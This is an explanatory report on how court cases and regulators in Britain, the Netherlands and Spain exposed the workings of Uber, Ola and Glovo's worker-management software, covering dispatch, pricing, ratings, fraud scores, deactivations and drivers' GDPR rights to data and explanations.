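# What lawsuits over algorithmic management revealed about how the systems behaved

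## How software manages workers, and how the law can make it explain itself

Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, price, monitor, rate or end people's work, with a human manager deciding little or nothing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses a broader definition, described in MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), that includes software that only partly automates a manager's tasks. The practice became familiar through ride-hailing and food delivery. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that it has since spread to cleaning, care work and translation, and that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Some warehouses and school districts have used similar software on ordinary employees.

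Companies that manage workers with software rarely say how the software behaves. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a paper on food delivery, describes a severe information asymmetry in which the platform holds vast data on couriers' behaviour but gives them minimal instructions in return. Drivers, couriers, warehouse workers and teachers have gone to court over such systems, and their cases revealed a good deal about what the systems did to workers in practice, as opposed to what their makers say they do or what tests show.

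### One driver's day

Uber outlines its software in the privacy notice it gives to drivers, and that notice and a few other company documents are enough to follow an imaginary driver from morning to night. These documents are the company's own account, so they describe how the software is designed but do not establish how it behaves in use.

Some mornings an Uber driver has to take a selfie before she can go online. Uber (2026) says that in this Real-Time ID Check, facial recognition software compares the selfie with her profile photo where the law permits. She sees a camera frame, and then the app either lets her in or blocks her. After that, her phone reports her location even when the app is open in the background, and Uber ordinarily keeps location and trip records for seven years.

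The next step is dispatch, the automated choice of which worker gets which job offer. According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the software used to give each passenger the closest car. It now waits a few seconds, gathers nearby passengers and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to shorten the average wait. In the company's example, serving two passengers in order of request makes one wait two minutes and the other nine, while pairing them as a batch makes each wait four. The closest driver can therefore lose an offer because a different pairing shortens the average wait. Uber lists location, destination, traffic and "historical data" among the factors, and adds that they may differ from place to place. Only the company can see the weight of each factor and the other drivers in the batch. Our driver sees one offer or none, so she can't tell whether she has been idle for half an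 hour because demand is low or because the software keeps choosing other drivers.

In some cities, Uber pays drivers a base fare plus fixed rates for time and distance, which they can check with a calculator. In others it uses dynamic pay, in which an undisclosed model sets the pay for each trip separately. The driver sees an "upfront fare" before accepting, and Uber lists the inputs (driving conditions, similar destinations, demand, tolls, surge pricing, promotions) but not the formula. Uber also sets the passenger's fare, as Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. The company can therefore calculate its take rate, the share of the passenger's fare it keeps, for every trip, but a driver who knows only her own pay cannot. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a paper on ride-hailing, cites an analysis of more than a million posts in driver forums,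 which found that drivers most wanted companies to disclose pricing, promotions, routing and dispatch rules.

After the trip, the passenger gives the driver between one and five stars. She can look up her average and a breakdown of it, and passengers can see the average too. In the United States, the average covers the last 500 ratings, according to Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025), so a one-star rating in place of a five-star one lowers it by only 0.008. But each city has a minimum, and a driver who falls below it can lose part or all of her access. Uber leaves out ratings from passengers it considers overly negative or biased. In slides for Minnesota officials, Uber (2023) stated that it tells the driver about each exclusion four days later. She has no way to check how the software identifies biased passengers or how many it misses.

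Fraud detection runs all day, out of the driver's sight. The software compares her location, payments and use of the app with past data to find unusual behaviour. Uber counts deliberately lengthening a trip as fraud, so a person or a program has to decide whether a detour was deliberate. Ola, a rival ride-hailing firm, kept similar records, including a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of a lawsuit against it.

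The last step is deactivation, the temporary or permanent closing of a worker's account, which stops the work and the income. Uber promises in its notice that specialised staff will review by hand any document or photo the software flags. It makes no such promise for suspicious patterns of behaviour, stating only that it "may limit your access to our services". Drivers receive a message, which in one group of cases summarised by WageIndicator told them that they had committed fraud and broken their contract. The drivers in those cases had no personal contact with the company. In Colorado, a driver now has 30 days to appeal and Uber ordinarily has 14 days to answer.

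Uber's documents do not settle how its system works. Its Colorado policy says that it never uses phone sensor data to trigger an account review. Its 2026 notice lists "driving insights" from the phone, such as harsh braking and speeding, among the data it uses to identify unsafe drivers, and says that being identified this way can lead to deactivation. Both statements may be true, since they date from different years and cover different territories, and something other than sensor data may trigger the review. A driver whose account was closed could not tell from either document why it happened.

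### What she can demand under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's data protection law since May 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people how it uses their data, even if they don't ask. Article 13 applies when the company collects the data from them, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a passenger's complaint. Companies like Uber publish privacy notices largely to meet this duty. These notices are written for all drivers, so they cannot explain what happened to a particular driver.

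Article 15 of the GDPR lets workers request a copy of their personal data and information on how the company uses it. If the company makes certain automated decisions, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that an Amsterdam court took this phrase to mean the main assessment criteria and their role in the decision, in enough detail for drivers to check that the processing was correct and lawful. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), found that drivers had to go through too many steps in Uber's app to reach the request form.

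Article 20, on data portability, lets a person take the data she has provided to a company, in machine-readable form, and pass it on to someone else. This is usually read to include what the app observed, such as her location, but not what the company inferred, such as a fraud score. The format matters to anyone who wants to combine the records of many drivers. WageIndicator reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that PDF files do not meet the format requirement.

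Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a specific law allows them. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human review, give their own view and contest the outcome. Human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. Gellert and colleagues note that European data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated if employees rubber-stamp it.

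Much of the litigation depends on how Articles 15 and 22 fit together. The duty to explain the logic applies most clearly to the decisions that Article 22 covers. A company can therefore avoid both the restriction and the duty to explain if it persuades the court that a human really made the decision, or that the effect on the driver was slight.

### Getting evidence in a lawsuit

American litigants have a stronger tool in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, data and testimony. In the federal courts, it covers any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case, which can include internal emails, databases and source code. Lawyers can also question the company's engineers under oath before trial. The company will usually ask for a protective order limiting how the other side or its expert can use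 the confidential material they see, so an expert may learn exactly how a system works and be unable to tell the public.

Civil procedure in continental Europe has no stage comparable to American discovery. A party must ask the judge for particular documents, show an interest in them and describe them fairly closely. (English courts impose a wider duty of disclosure, though it is still narrower than American discovery.) This is difficult for workers managed by software, who must know roughly what records exist before they can ask for them. That difficulty helps explain why European drivers used the GDPR. In two of the early Amsterdam cases, according to Gellert and colleagues, drivers made access requests to gather proof that they were employees.

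The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under Dutch law, whoever asserts a fact must generally prove it, but the GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it has complied. Whether the second rule partly reverses the first seems to be an open question, raised in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a law blog hosted by Leiden University. Other laws shift the burden explicitly. In EU discrimination law, which the Bologna court applied to Deliveroo, a claimant needs only to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the company must then disprove it. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the platform must prove that the worker is self-employed, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. A court may also draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against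 a party because it failed to produce evidence that it controlled.

Such rules are evidence-forcing: they leave whoever holds information worse off for withholding it than for producing it. The ordinary burden of proof has the opposite effect when a worker sues a platform, because the worker has to prove what only the platform has recorded. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* notes that Article 9 of the directive adds a direct duty on platforms to reveal the main parameters of their automated decisions, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. Workers also gain a right to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

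A company can still ignore an order to disclose, so Dutch courts attach penalty payments that grow until it complies. These go to the claimants, whereas a regulator's fine goes to the state. ADCU, a British drivers' union, cites a ruling of 5 October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with an order to give drivers information. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that the court set the penalties at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that daily rate, a year of noncompliance costs about €1.5 million, which may be tolerable for a company of Uber's size.

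### Allegation, admission, finding, and failure of proof

"The software closed drivers' accounts by itself" can have very different standing depending on who said it and at what point in the case.

A claim about how a system behaved may be an allegation, meaning a party's untested assertion. In 2020 a French human rights league complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The grievances included automated disconnection from the platform, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint alone established only that the drivers believed they had been disconnected automatically.

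On its page about matching, Uber admits that it may test functionality and pricing "in ways not described on this page". Readers can take this admission more or less at face value, because the company gains nothing by inventing it. A company's assurance that humans review every deactivation is self-serving, so it deserves less trust until someone checks it.

A finding of fact is a court's decision, after weighing what the parties present, that something is true. When the Amsterdam District Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were employees, its reasons included the disciplining effect of the rating system, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. Findings can be overturned on appeal, and some rest on very little evidence. Dutch courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. Gellert and colleagues report that in March 2021 a court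 accepted Uber's account that a team of people decided on deactivations for fraud. It did so because the drivers had not disputed the account, although no one had tested the team's work.

Of the four, a ruling that a party has not proved a fact is the easiest to misread. In the first Ola case, the court held that the drivers had not shown that dispatch, earning profiles and the detection of irregularities affected them significantly enough for Article 22, although the systems had some effect on their behaviour. The court did not decide whether the effect was in fact significant. Two years later, the Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests against both companies (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it counted assigning rides and calculating fraud scores among the automated decisions that drivers could ask about.

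Regulators also investigate and make findings, which a court can overturn. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in August 2026 that Uber had deactivated drivers without human involvement. Uber maintains that its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company has appealed, and no court has given a final decision, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

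### Timeline to December 2026

Drivers first sued over their employment status, and the suits over data came later. The newest law, the Platform Work Directive, has barely begun to operate. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all other EU member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing it into national law. The four are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

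| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Drivers sue Uber in a federal court in California, claiming to be employees. |
| October 2016 | A London employment tribunal rules that Uber drivers are workers. |
| May 2017 | A federal judge in Texas allows Houston teachers to pursue a challenge to their software-generated scores. |
| 2020 | French drivers complain to the CNIL about Uber. |
| December 2020 | A court in Bologna rules against Deliveroo over the software that ranked its riders. |
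| February 2021 | The UK Supreme Court upholds the London tribunal's view, as Binns and colleagues recount. |
| March 2021 | The Amsterdam District Court decides the first three cases over drivers' data, two against Uber and one against Ola. |
| September 2021 | Amsterdam District Court rules that Uber drivers are employees. |
| April 2023 | The Amsterdam Court of Appeal grants most of the drivers' requests for information. |
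| October 2023 | The Amsterdam District Court holds Uber to penalty payments for disobeying the April order. |
| December 2023 | The Dutch regulator fines Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, according to the CNIL. |
| July 2024 | The same regulator fines Uber €290 million for sending data outside the EU. |
| October 2024 | The EU adopts the Platform Work Directive. |
| January 2026 | The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejects blanket employee status for Uber drivers, as Eurofound records. |
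| August 2026 | The Dutch regulator fines Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations. |
| 2 December 2026 | The deadline for the Platform Work Directive passes. |

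## What testimony and company documents showed in employment-status trials

### Why the courts had to examine the app

When a driver claims to be an employee, a court has to decide whether she works under a company's control or runs her own business. If she wins, the company owes her such things as a minimum wage and paid leave or, in the Netherlands, the pay set by the taxi industry's collective agreement. British law also grants the minimum wage and paid leave to "workers", a wider category that includes some people who are not full employees.

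Uber argued that it was an intermediary. In the agreement that London drivers had to accept from October 2015, it described the other party as "an independent company in the business of providing transportation services", although most drivers signed up as individuals. On paper, the driver contracted directly with the passenger and Uber only collected the money. The fare was "a recommended amount", which the driver could lower but not raise. After each trip, the app generated an invoice from the driver to the passenger, but Uber never sent the passenger a copy.

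In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that judges had to look at how the relationship worked in practice, and above all at how much control the company exercised, rather than start with the written agreement. The court also treated as void any clause meant to stop people from claiming their statutory rights. Dutch courts also consider how the parties carry out their agreement. Uber's drivers had no foreman and no fixed shifts, so any control the company had ran largely through the app. This gave judges a reason to examine the software, which they would not have had if they had simply accepted the written agreements.

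### The rules of the London app in 2016

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, two licensed London drivers, brought the British test case. An employment tribunal heard it in 2016, when Uber had about 30,000 drivers in the London area. Uber argued that it was only an app firm whose platform helped drivers meet passengers. The tribunal called that notion "absurd", according to Legal Island's summary of the case (2016). Uber lost at the tribunal and in three appeals. The Supreme Court did not rehear the evidence, so its 2021 judgment describes the app as the tribunal found it in 2016.

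A driver who received a trip request saw the passenger's first name and rating and had ten seconds to accept. The driver learned the destination only after picking up the passenger. The Supreme Court considered withholding the destination a form of control, because drivers could not decline a trip based on where it was going.

Uber set a minimum acceptance rate for trips, which was 80% according to evidence before the tribunal, and warned drivers who fell below it. If a driver's rate did not improve, the warnings escalated until the app logged him off for ten minutes after he declined three trips in a row. Uber ran a similar system for drivers who cancelled trips they had accepted. It called the log-off a "penalty" in an internal document. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, compared it to docking an employee's pay because the driver could not earn while logged off.

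The tribunal also found that once a driver had completed 200 trips, an average rating below 4.4 out of 5 triggered a series of "quality interventions". If the driver's average did not get back to 4.4, Uber deactivated his account. The court concluded that Uber used ratings purely to manage performance and to decide whom to remove. Unlike customers of hotel-booking sites, Uber's passengers could not use ratings to make a choice, because they could not choose their driver.

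Uber replied that refusals and cancellations delay and annoy passengers. Lord Leggatt did not doubt this, but held that a system could serve the company's commercial interests and still put drivers in a subordinate position. The Law Society of Scotland's *Uber drivers are workers, not self employed, tribunal rules* (2016) reported that Uber also stressed that drivers did not have to log on. The court agreed that drivers chose when, where and how much to work, but upheld the tribunal's view that they were working whenever they were logged in, within their licensed territory and willing to accept trips. This definition matters for calculating hourly pay.

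The evidence was more than four years old by the time of the final judgment. According to *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, Uber responded that the ruling concerned "a small group of drivers using the Uber app in 2016" and that drivers could now see the price and destination of each trip. This may well have been true, and it did not contradict the tribunal's findings.

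### Glovo's courier score

The Spanish Supreme Court ruled on 25 September 2020 that a courier for Glovo, a delivery platform based in Barcelona, was an employee. Glovo scored its couriers out of five, based on customers' ratings, efficiency on recent orders, and work during peak hours. It deducted 0.3 points each time a courier was unavailable during a slot he had booked, unless he could justify the absence. Couriers with higher scores had priority for incoming jobs.

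Glovo's main argument that its couriers were self-employed was that they could choose their hours and refuse orders. The court found that the company's scoring of couriers undercut this freedom. A courier who avoided busy hours, such as Friday nights, lost points and with them his chance of getting work later, so managers did not have to order couriers to work those hours.

The 0.3-point deduction is precise enough for a courier to check. The three factors in his score are less useful, because he can't tell from them how much each one counts or whether Glovo measured his efficiency correctly.

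### "Modern employer authority" in Amsterdam

The Dutch trade union federation FNV sued to make Uber follow the taxi industry's collective agreement, which would apply only if the drivers were employees. The Amsterdam District Court held a hearing in June 2021 and ruled for FNV on 13 September. Neither side seriously disputed most of what the court recorded about the app, so neither had to prove it.

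The rules resembled those in London, but the numbers differed:

| | London, 2016 | Netherlands, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing trips | Warnings below 80% acceptance, then a ten-minute log-off after three refusals in a row | Log-out after three ignored trips in a row; the driver can log in again |
| Cancelling accepted trips | Warnings above a set rate, then a ten-minute log-off | Uber may block access above a 20% cancellation rate |
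| Average rating that puts the account at risk | Below 4.4, after 200 trips | Below 4.5 |
| Take rate | 20% for the two test claimants | 25% |

Uber's app gave Dutch drivers less information than its terms promised. Under the terms in force from July 2020, drivers would see a passenger's destination before deciding whether to accept a trip. The court found that an offer contained the pick-up point, the expected driving time and the passenger's rating, plus a notice if the trip would take more than 30 minutes. At the hearing, Uber said it deliberately limited the information so that drivers could not accept only the trips that paid best. Four months earlier, it had told the British public that drivers could see where each trip was going, though the app may have differed between the two countries.

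Uber acknowledged at the hearing that it could change the app's settings, and that this affected the ranks drivers could reach and therefore the trips they were offered. Drivers needed an average rating of at least 4.85 and a cancellation rate of no more than 4% to earn Gold, Platinum or Diamond status. At Schiphol airport, the app put Diamond drivers at the front of the digital queue. Platinum drivers had priority for another trip when several drivers were at the departures hall. Only 2.1% of drivers were Diamond and 4.7% were Platinum.

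From these facts the court reasoned that employers now exercise authority more indirectly, and often digitally. Uber sets the price and the terms drivers must accept before they can log in, and its algorithm determines which driver gets which offer. Ratings discipline drivers because those with a low average can lose access and those with a high one can get better trips. Uber also makes the final decision on passengers' complaints. The court called this combination "modern employer authority". It accepted that drivers could refuse trips, set their own hours and use rival apps, but held that they were subject to the algorithm once they logged in.

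Uber's own rules establish that ratings affect access to the platform and the supply of trips at Schiphol, the court's only example of an effect on trip supply. The court's reasoning is weaker for trips elsewhere, because the court did not examine whether a driver with a 4.6 average got fewer or worse offers than one with a 4.9 on an ordinary street in Utrecht.

### Thresholds without error rates

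Company documents and testimony are good evidence of a system's rules. Uber's internal use of the word "penalty" was not self-serving, and neither was its explanation of why it limited trip information. Drivers can testify about what happened to them when a rule took effect, and lawyers can ask the company's witnesses why the rule exists.

This evidence is much weaker on how well the software worked. The judgments give the rating below which Uber could remove a driver, but do not establish how many drivers it removed or how many of them had been rated unfairly. A Dutch driver with a poor phone signal might have appeared to ignore three trips in a row, and nobody measured how often that happened. The Amsterdam court's description of the matching algorithm added little to what Uber tells the public.

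Neither side needed an error rate to win, because whether a company controls a driver doesn't depend on whether its software makes mistakes. Uber also defended its penalties by saying they kept waiting times down. The Supreme Court could accept this without seeing any data, because it made no difference to the result.

Uber and the union FNV disagreed about how much drivers earned. FNV put the average Dutch driver's gross earnings at about €9.05 an hour, below the minimum wage, and Uber put them at about €24.48. FNV argued that Uber had left out the time drivers spent waiting for trips, refuelling and washing their cars. The Amsterdam District Court did not need to choose between these figures to rule that the drivers were employees, and it left pay for waiting time to a later dispute over the collective agreement.

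FNV claimed €400,000 for the work of finding out the rules. It said its staff had spent at least 5,527 hours on this, partly by interviewing people and going through contracts and regulations. The court found the union's one-page summary of these costs too vague to justify that sum and awarded €50,000 in damages, a tenth of FNV's total claim.

A status trial can examine a company's practice in more detail if the parties dispute whether it really applies a rule. In *Afshar Ors v Addison Lee Ltd* (2025), a British employment tribunal spent 38 paragraphs on whether Addison Lee, a London car and courier firm that had lost an earlier case, still imposed economic sanctions on drivers who refused jobs. The evidence included statistics.

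### Whether the Dutch findings survived on appeal

Uber appealed, and several drivers joined the case on its side. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to consider nine circumstances that the Dutch Supreme Court had listed in a March 2023 case about Deliveroo. They include how the parties determine the work and the pay, how far the work is embedded in the company's organisation, and who bears the commercial risk. The ninth is whether the worker behaves as an entrepreneur, for example by building a reputation or serving other clients.

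In October 2023 the appeal court concluded that the first eight circumstances, taken together, pointed towards employment. The court took into account, among other things, that Uber largely determines how drivers do their work and sets their pay, according to a summary by VATupdate, a tax news site. The ninth circumstance, entrepreneurship, was harder to assess because the drivers on Uber's side had described themselves as entrepreneurs and FNV had not disputed this. The court therefore asked the Supreme Court how much entrepreneurship should count.

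The Supreme Court (Hoge Raad, 2025) answered that none of the nine circumstances ranks above the others and that a driver's business activities outside Uber also count. One driver can therefore be an employee while another, doing identical work through the same app under the same rules, is not. The court's summary of the facts repeated much of the district court's, including the matching algorithm, the 20% cancellation limit and the requirements for Gold, Platinum and Diamond status. It left out the 4.5 rating threshold and the log-out after three ignored trips, but the court was answering questions of law, so the omission is not evidence that it doubted those two rules.

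On 27 January 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the 2021 judgment. Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026) reports that the court held that six drivers who had joined Uber's side were self-employed, citing their investment in their cars, their freedom to choose their hours and their ability to accept or reject trips. *Ruling in FNV Uber case important for freelancers and clients*, by the staffing firm HeadFirst, explains that the court could not tell which other drivers might be employees because it had no concrete information about their circumstances. Koot, a Dutch employment lawyer, thinks a driver who works only for Uber, has little freedom to decline trips and has no clients of her own may still be an employee.

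The reversal is weak evidence that the district court misunderstood the software, because the reported reasons mostly concern the drivers' own businesses. The exception is the freedom to reject trips, which both courts acknowledged. The district court thought that automatic log-outs and the rest of Uber's system outweighed this freedom, while the appeal court treated it as a sign of independence. The ruling also did not settle the matter for other platforms. In June 2026 an Amsterdam appeal court held that Temper, an app for short shifts in hospitality, retail and logistics, was legally a temp agency, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Temper gig workers could be owed back pay after ruling*.

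FNV had built its case on rules that applied to every driver. After the Supreme Court's answer, FNV needed evidence about individual drivers: how many hours each one drove, how often they refused trips and how much of their income came from Uber. Uber's records could supply much of this, but not drivers' earnings from other clients.

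## What the Amsterdam courts ordered Uber and Ola to disclose

British drivers began asking for individual records of this kind in 2020. *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber's algorithms know* (Meyer, 2020) reported that July that they were turning to EU privacy law. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021), James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had brought the London employment case, led the action, and a driver from Portugal joined it. The group brought three lawsuits. One contested deactivations by Uber. In the other two, one against Uber and one against Ola, drivers demanded their data and an explanation of the software that used it.

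### What the drivers asked for and what they had received

The drivers belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which Farrar and Aslam had helped to found. They had the support of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that Farrar set up as a data trust to make access requests for many workers and pool the results for comparison. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* explains that they sued in Amsterdam because both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands. On appeal, only six British drivers pursued the case against Uber and three pursued the one against Ola, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* (2023).

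The drivers wanted all the personal data the companies held on them, in a form a computer could read. They also wanted to know which decisions the software made on its own, and how. Uber had sent some digital files and a general description of the data in PDF format, and Ola had sent digital files and copies of documents. Such files are of limited use because a list of completed trips, for example, shows a driver what he earned but not which trips the software offered to someone else.

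### Using privacy law to help a union

Both companies argued that the drivers were abusing their rights by seeking the data to strengthen their position in collective bargaining. Ola told the court that the drivers had "no interest of their own" and were acting for ADCU or for drivers in general, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The companies were right about the motive. The drivers openly wanted to prove that they were employees, and a union that can compare many drivers' pay is better placed to bargain.

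The District Court rejected the objection because people do not have to give a reason for an access request, so a driver with a second reason for making one is not abusing the law. In October 2023, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a dental patient could have a free copy of his records even if he wanted them for a malpractice claim. If Uber and Ola had won this point, companies could have refused requests from almost any worker in a dispute with them, and those workers need the data most.

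### Asking for data without knowing that it exists

The companies had more success arguing that the requests were too vague. The GDPR's preamble allows a company that holds a lot of data on someone to ask which data that person means. Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam* records that the District Court held a request to Ola for all personal data to be too general and went through the categories the drivers had named. Ola did not have to hand over customer transactions, GPS data or the history of accepted and cancelled bookings. WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the Ola case explains that the drivers had not made it clear enough that these records were missing from Ola's driver app.

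The drivers' side complained that this put the burden on workers instead of on the companies that held the data, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. They argued that workers could not specify data whose existence the companies had hidden. This argument is convincing for anything a company infers about a driver, since nobody would think to ask for an "earning profile" without having heard that Ola kept one. It is less convincing for bookings and locations, because drivers know those records exist and can check the app for them.

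The drivers did much better on appeal. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, said the court had largely rejected the companies' objections, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Drivers making new requests will still have trouble knowing what to ask for, because workers cannot easily see enough of a platform's data processing, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

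### What each court ordered, system by system

The District Court ruled that drivers could ask to see the personal data a system used about them, whether or not the system made decisions by itself. They were entitled to an explanation of its logic only if its decisions met Article 22's test of being fully automated and having a significant effect. On 4 April 2023, the Court of Appeal kept this rule but found that many more of the systems met the test.

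| System | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's dispatch ("batched matching") | No explanation | Explanation |
| Uber's upfront pricing | No explanation | Explanation |
| Uber's average ratings | Anonymised ratings for individual trips | Explanation |
| Uber's internal notes and tags | Nothing | Driver profiles and tags |
| Ola's fraud probability score | The data used, but no explanation | Explanation |
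| Ola's earnings profile | The data used, but no explanation | Explanation |
| Ola's fare deductions | The data used and an explanation | Drivers had already won |

The drivers' clearest success in 2021 concerned the money Ola's computers deducted from drivers for trips they classed as invalid. The District Court considered the effect of these deductions significant because they changed what a driver was owed under his contract with Ola, and it ordered the company to explain the logic behind them. Gellert and colleagues believe this was the first time any court in Europe had ordered a company to explain the logic of an automated decision under the GDPR.

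The drivers could prove the effect of a deduction because they could see that money was missing, but they had no comparable record of the trips the software offered other drivers. If drivers must prove that a system significantly affects them before they can learn how it works, they will have the most difficulty getting disclosure about the systems whose effects they can see least.

This happened with Uber's dispatch system in 2021. Nobody had suggested that Uber's staff matched passengers with drivers, but the District Court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why pairing in batches affected them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A spokesperson for Uber overstated the ruling, telling Computer Weekly that, according to the court, the dispatch system "does not equate to automated decision-making". In the Ola case, the court thought that the company had already given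 enough information about matching.

The Court of Appeal decided that assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers all met the test. Its reasoning is clearest for upfront pricing, in which Uber's software sets the price before the trip. Worker Info Exchange's announcement of the ruling, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes the court as calling the prices "successive decisions, each with financial consequences that determine the income they can earn". One price rarely matters much to a driver, but if he earns 50p less on each of 15 trips a day, he loses £1,800 over 240 working days.

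The court based its reasoning on the fact that Uber's software set the price of every trip and so determined the driver's income. It did not find that Uber had underpaid anyone, and its reasoning would apply equally if Uber paid every driver generously. The drivers wanted an explanation partly to find out whether the prices were fair.

Mike (2026) generalizes this reasoning in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, arguing that a series of automated steps can count as significant if their combined effect on someone's livelihood is large. He distinguishes between failing to get one job, which he does not consider significant, and being flagged or moved down a ranking, which also affects later opportunities. The distinction is sensible, but drivers who see only their own offers would find it hard to apply.

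Ratings were easier to deal with because the drivers already knew that the system averaged passengers' stars. The District Court ordered both companies to give drivers the individual ratings without identifying the passengers. A driver who has all the ratings that count toward his average can recalculate it and check it against the one in the app. He can't tell from the average whether a one-star rating was fair, and if the company removes too much detail to protect the passenger, he may not remember the trip.

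According to WageIndicator, the District Court found that Ola's fraud probability score involved using personal data to build a risk profile that predicted a driver's behaviour and reliability. It ordered Ola to show the drivers the data used in this profile and in the earnings profile. The order also covered Guardian, a system that detects irregularities. A driver who received only this data might learn that Ola had considered his cancelled bookings, but not whether they had raised his score or by how much.

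The Court of Appeal closed this gap by ordering Ola to give meaningful information about how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The court rejected an argument similar to one companies often make against disclosure demands, that a score is only an input to a later decision. Mike reads the ruling as covering intermediate outputs in general when they shape what happens next. Neither Amsterdam court tested how often Ola's fraud score was wrong, so the case established that drivers had such scores but not whether the scores were reliable.

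The drivers also believed that Uber staff kept notes on their profiles, along with tags such as "inappropriate behaviour". The District Court refused to order access to either, treating them as internal assessments that a driver could not check for accuracy. Worker Info Exchange says that on appeal the drivers won access to their internal profiles and the performance tags attached to them. A tag can matter a great deal when a driver's account is under review, because the employee who opens the file may read the tag before anything the driver has written.

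The Court of Appeal turned down one driver's request, and Metikoš criticises the court for limiting explanations to solely automated decisions. The Dutch wording of Article 15 can also cover partly automated decisions. The court preferred a narrower reading based on the English and French versions, but Metikoš argues that those also allow the broader reading. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not solely automated.

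### Factors and weights, but not source code

According to Metikoš, the Court of Appeal required Uber to name the factors its software considered and their respective weights "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case, the court added that the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which the Dutch courts drew on, companies need not disclose the full algorithm. The court also thought that disclosing only this partial information would sufficiently protect the companies' trade secrets.

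Suppose that dispatch software gives each driver a score of 0.7*a* + 0.3*p*, where *a* measures how quickly she can reach the passenger and *p* is the predicted probability that she will accept the trip, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A driver who knows these weights can tell that refusing trips may reduce the number of offers she gets later.

Suppose that she has an *a* of 0.8 and a *p* of 0.5, which gives her a score of 0.71. Another driver has an *a* of 0.7 and a *p* of 0.9, so he scores 0.76 and gets the trip. She could have reached the passenger sooner, but she lost the trip because the software predicted that she might refuse it. To work this out, she would need not only the weights but also her own values and at least the score she had to beat.

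Aggregate weights can also hide a factor that matters only to a few people. If a high fraud score keeps 2% of drivers from getting airport trips and makes no difference to the other 98%, its average weight will look small.

Scholars disagree about whether the Court of Appeal required an explanation of individual decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reads the ruling as requiring only weights that describe the system's decisions as a whole, and reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Metikoš thinks it is arguable that Uber and Ola had to explain the actual decisions, since drivers had to be able to understand the reasons for them. The judgments support both readings, because a company can give accurate average weights without explaining why a particular driver lost a trip.

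Later law supports the more demanding reading. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. Mike, summarising an earlier version of the survey, reports that the case law consistently requires explanations specific enough for a person to contest the decision. He adds that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this standard in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check.

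In that case the Court of Justice held that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could show how far a change in someone's data would have changed the result. In the dispatch example, the software's owner could tell the driver that she would have received the trip if her predicted probability of accepting had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, which would have raised her score to 0.77, just above the other driver's. She could then dispute that prediction, or accept more trips, without seeing the code.

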